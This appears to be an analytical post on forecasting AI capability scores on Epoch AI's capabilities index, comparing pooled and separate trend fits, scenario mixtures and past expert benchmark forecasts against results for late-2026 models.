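The shared-slope fit narrows Anthropic's range from ±5.0 to ±3.3, but only about half of that reduction comes from the slope itself. With the shared slope and Anthropic's own, larger scatter, the range is about ±4.2. The rest of the reduction comes from assuming that Anthropic's models will scatter only as much as the average of the two developers. That assumption also widens OpenAI's range from ±3.2 to ±3.5.

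The narrower range is therefore justified if the slopes are close and the scatter is equally wide. The tests on these nineteen scores rejected neither condition, but they had little power to do so. The slope test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.8 points a year. If Anthropic's true slope were higher than OpenAI's by that much, the common-slope forecast for January would be 3.2 points too low on average, and a range of ±3.3 points would contain the actual score only about half the time. If the true difference were 1.6 points a year, the forecast would be only about 1 point too low on average.

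As another check, we can give each of the ten expanding-window predictions, from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, a 90% interval based only on models released earlier. Eight of the ten scores fell inside their intervals both with separate lines and with a common slope, so the common slope's narrower intervals did not reduce coverage in this small sample.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 fell outside the range under both treatments. Eight out of ten is unremarkable for a 90% interval, but both misses were Anthropic models above the range, so the errors don't look much like the symmetric, independent ones in the formula. A cautious forecaster would share the slope but keep Anthropic's own scatter, and report ±4.2.

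### Epoch AI's projection and its interval

Epoch AI projects the industry frontier instead of single developers, and builds its interval differently. It starts from 500 bootstrap versions of the index. In each version it works out the frontier of reasoning models again and fits a line, which gives an intercept a, a slope b, a scatter s and degrees of freedom ν. The probability that a model released on date t scores below x is then the average over all 500:

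F(x) = (1/500) × Σ F_ν((x − a − bt) / s)

where F_ν is the distribution function of Student's t. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this distribution are the limits of the 90% range.

The projection for 26 November 2026, made from the scores of 1 September, was 168.6, with a range from 165.0 to 174.7. The textbook formula applied to the same thirteen models gives a range from 166.0 to 171.1, about half as wide. Most of the difference comes from error in the index itself, which the textbook formula does not include.

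Epoch AI's range is also lopsided, with its upper limit 6.1 points above the trend and its lower limit only 3.6 below. This is probably because of the two anchors, since a bootstrap version in which GPT-5 has a small lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet stretches all scores above GPT-5's. The range is narrowest around June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out, and widens after that.

The average treats each of the 500 lines as exact, so the range leaves out the slope error that comes from the models' own scatter. Including this error would widen the November range by only about 4%. Like the textbook formula, the method also assumes that the straight line continues.

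### The November models

These forecasts can be checked against two later models. Bogaart and colleagues reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 173.4, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. GPT-6.2 Astra then matched Fable 5.2, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

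Epoch AI's projection for 12 November was 168.0, with a range from 164.5 to 174.1. If the score is 173.4, both models landed near the top of that range, about 5.4 points above the trend. If it is 174, they landed almost exactly at the upper limit. Both were about 3 points outside the textbook range for the same frontier.

The developer forecasts did worse. The table gives each treatment's forecast for 15 November and how far above it a score of 173.4 lies.

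| Treatment | OpenAI forecast | GPT-6.2 Astra's error | Anthropic forecast | Claude Fable 5.2's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines | 168.1 ± 3.1 | +5.3 | 166.0 ± 4.8 | +7.4 |
| Partial pooling | 168.3 ± 3.0 | +5.1 | 165.4 ± 4.4 | +8.0 |
| Common slope | 168.7 ± 3.4 | +4.7 | 165.2 ± 3.2 | +8.2 |
| One line for both | 166.0 ± 4.8 | +7.4 | 166.0 ± 4.8 | +7.4 |

All eight forecast intervals missed the later models' results. For Anthropic, the choice of how far to pool moved the forecast by less than a point, while the forecast missed by 7 to 8 points, so pooling was not the main problem.

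However, the comparison mixes two versions of the index. The forecasts use September's least-squares scores, while the November scores use the Bayesian method. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) dates the switch to 4 November. The switch changed scores by about a point on average. Subtracting a point from the November scores leaves all eight misses in place, though the common-slope forecast for OpenAI then misses only narrowly.

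Even if the average shift is one point, the shift could be larger at the top of the scale. No anchor fixes the scale above GPT-5, and the clipping problem that Tim H raised would affect the newest models most. But the new method could fully explain why Fable 5.2 is above Epoch AI's September trend only if it had stretched every distance above GPT-5 by 30%. That seems implausible, and Bogaart and colleagues also describe the score as higher than they would have predicted from the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

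The index's scores also change when its method does not. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's scores as 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they were 162.5 and 161.7. A clean test would refit the trend on the new version, using only models released before September, and compare the November models with that trend.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the two highest scorers of the autumn, so checking the forecast against only them exaggerates the miss. Gemini 4 Carbon was only about 2 points above the trend. A fair count would include every developer record since September, including those set by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The two misses also aren't independent, because they came in the same month and share any error in the index.

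Anthropic's record rose by 10.9 points in about five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, a rate of 26 points a year. This resembles METR's finding of nearly doubled progress inside the company. But the rate is based on only two data points, and scatter alone gives it a standard error of about 6 points a year.

The January forecasts are out of date because any new record from either company now has to beat about 173.4. That is above the upper limit for OpenAI under three of the four treatments, and above every upper limit for Anthropic.

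### Mixing scenarios to allow for a break

The intervals failed partly because they gave no weight to a change in the rate of progress. A forecaster can account for this possibility by writing down a few scenarios, giving each a probability, and combining their distributions.

This example is a forecast for Anthropic on 1 January 2027, made in September. The common-slope line was at 158.8 when Fable 5 came out in June. The weights below are invented, and each scenario has a standard deviation of 2 points, which matches the ±3.3 above.

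| Pace since June 2026 | Points a year | Probability | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.6 | 70% | 167.0 |
| Doubled | 29.2 | 20% | 175.3 |
| Halved | 7.3 | 10% | 162.9 |

The average forecast is

0.7 × 167.0 + 0.2 × 175.3 + 0.1 × 162.9 = 168.3

which is only 1.3 points above the forecast without a break. The range changes far more. To find its limits, the forecaster looks for the scores that the combined distribution falls below 5% and 95% of the time. These are 162.5 and 176.6, so the interval is more than twice as wide as before, and most of the extra width is on the upper side.

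Averaging the slopes instead would discard the disagreement that the scenarios were supposed to represent. The weighted average slope is 16.8 points a year, which gives the same central forecast of 168.3, but with the old range of ±3.3. The probability of a score above 172 would then be about 3%, compared with 19% for the mixture.

On 15 November, the mixture would have given a score of 173.4 or more a probability of about 3%. The common-slope forecast alone gave it about one chance in 5,000. (After the fact it's easy to choose weights that look wise, so a forecaster should record them in advance.)

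Updating the weights with Bayes' rule would now put more than 99% on the doubled pace, but only because no other scenario on the list comes close to 173.4. A one-time jump or a stretched index would fit the result about as well. The list should therefore include at least one scenario in which the level changes but the slope stays the same.

These scenarios describe a break that may already have happened by September. For breaks still to come, one simple assumption is a constant rate of λ breaks a year, so that the probability of at least one within h years is

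1 − exp(−λh)

In the three and a half years or so since GPT-4, the frontier has had one fairly clear change of pace and one disputed one, so λ is perhaps 0.3 to 0.6 per year. At 0.5, the probability of at least one change is 15% over four months, 39% over one year and 63% over two. A rate based on one or two events is little better than a guess, but it is still better than the rate of zero that an ordinary prediction interval assumes.

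A later break also has less time to affect scores. If the pace doubled halfway between September and January, the change would add only about 2.4 points by the forecast date. The bigger risk for a four-month forecast is therefore a change that has already happened but doesn't yet show in the scores. Future breaks matter more when the forecast covers two years.

### From an index forecast to a benchmark score

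An ECI forecast of 169.9 is hard for most readers to interpret. The equation behind the index, σ(α(C − D)), converts it into an expected benchmark score, and Epoch AI publishes the curve for each benchmark.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits such curves to Epoch AI's data. On its curve for FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, a score of 50% corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 and a score of 95% to about 176. The difficulty D is therefore 161.6. Since the logit of 95% is 2.94, the slope α is 2.94 / 14.4 = 0.204. For OpenAI's separate-line forecast,

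0.204 × (169.9 − 161.6) = 1.69, and σ(1.69) = 0.84

The expected score on 1 January is about 84%. Converting the ends of the interval gives a range from 74% to 91%. Anthropic's forecast of 168.0 ± 5.0 converts to 79%, with a range from 57% to 91%. The ranges are lopsided because the curve flattens towards the top.

The same flattening affects forecasts that mix scenarios, so the forecaster should convert each scenario separately and average the results. This gives Anthropic about 77%. Converting the average forecast of 168.3 instead gives 80%, which is too high.

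These ranges cover only the uncertainty in the index forecast. A benchmark's own noise, at a level of 0.1, adds a typical error of about 7 points at 84%. The curve is also uncertain, and the post warns readers to be very skeptical of its specific curves.

A curve fitted to very few models can be badly wrong. In an older table from Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and a FrontierMath score of 8%, while GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 and a score of 19%. The logistic curve through those two points predicts a score of 75% at an ECI of 150, but GPT-5, whose ECI is set at 150 by definition, scored 27%.

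By contrast, almost any forecast looks right on a benchmark near its ceiling. ARC-AGI's curve implies a score of 99.2% at OpenAI's mid-November forecast and 99.7% at GPT-6.2 Astra's actual ECI. Astra scored 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. That score is within about a percentage point of both, so we can't use it to distinguish between them. Taken alone, 98.5% would imply an ECI of only 165.

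Still, forecasts are worth stating as benchmark scores, because a recorded score on a fixed version of a test doesn't change, whereas Epoch AI can revise a model's ECI years later. If the forecaster chooses a benchmark on which the next model should score 30% to 80%, the score will also be an informative check on the forecast.

### The record of such forecasts

Ho and colleagues tested their method by forecasting retrospectively from the start of September 2024. They report that a straight line through the frontier up to then would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They chose the most unfavourable date they could, since reasoning models arrived that month and set every later record in their data.

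"Slightly" may understate the miss. In their fit with a break, the frontier rose by 0.352 capability units a year before spring 2024. Extending that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 gives about 2.2 at GPT-5's release. GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is higher by the equivalent of about 10 ECI points. The same calculation on Epoch AI's September 2026 table, where the frontier starts with GPT-4, gives 131 at GPT-5's release, a miss of 19 points. The result of a backtest depends heavily on where the history starts.

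In late 2025, Ho and colleagues also forecast future capability. They estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and extrapolated to about 4.4 units by October 2028, or roughly 192 on the ECI scale. That date hasn't arrived, but the forecast has been too low so far. Starting from GPT-5, growth of 0.55 units a year would reach an ECI score of about 166.5 by mid-November 2026, and even 0.67 would reach only about 170. They warned that AI's contribution to research could make the forecast too low.

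People who forecast benchmarks directly have a mixed record. The AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of that year with the results. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the human expert baseline is 1. OSWorld tests computer use, and Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
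|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(For RE-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath, the starting scores include OpenAI's o3, whose results came out while the survey was open.)

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, even though the scores moved a lot. The worst forecast, for Cybench, was off by 20 points. Based on participants' explanations, Epoch AI suspects that many relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending its trend, and that some expected companies not to publish high cyberattack scores.

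The forecast was 7 percentage points too high for SWE-Bench Verified and 13 too low for OSWorld, but both errors are about 0.55 in logits. The 88% forecast for SWE-Bench Verified may have been close to unreachable. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%, but OpenAI's later audit found enough flawed problems to imply a ceiling of about 84%. Some RE-Bench forecasts were also above the highest score theoretically possible, about 1.82. Checking forecasts against a benchmark's ceiling is an easy way to avoid this kind of error.

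Experts' forecasts were less accurate for a harder coding test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

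The five-year forecast was overtaken within weeks, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems because the test was so small. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. With 15 problems, a 33% score has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

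The low starting point also made the question hard. Ho and colleagues, citing 2024 work by David Owen, note that performance is especially difficult to forecast before models reach the steep part of a benchmark's curve. The best models were answering one question in fifteen correctly, so they were still on the flat part, where the benchmark's own scores provide almost no information for fitting a trend.
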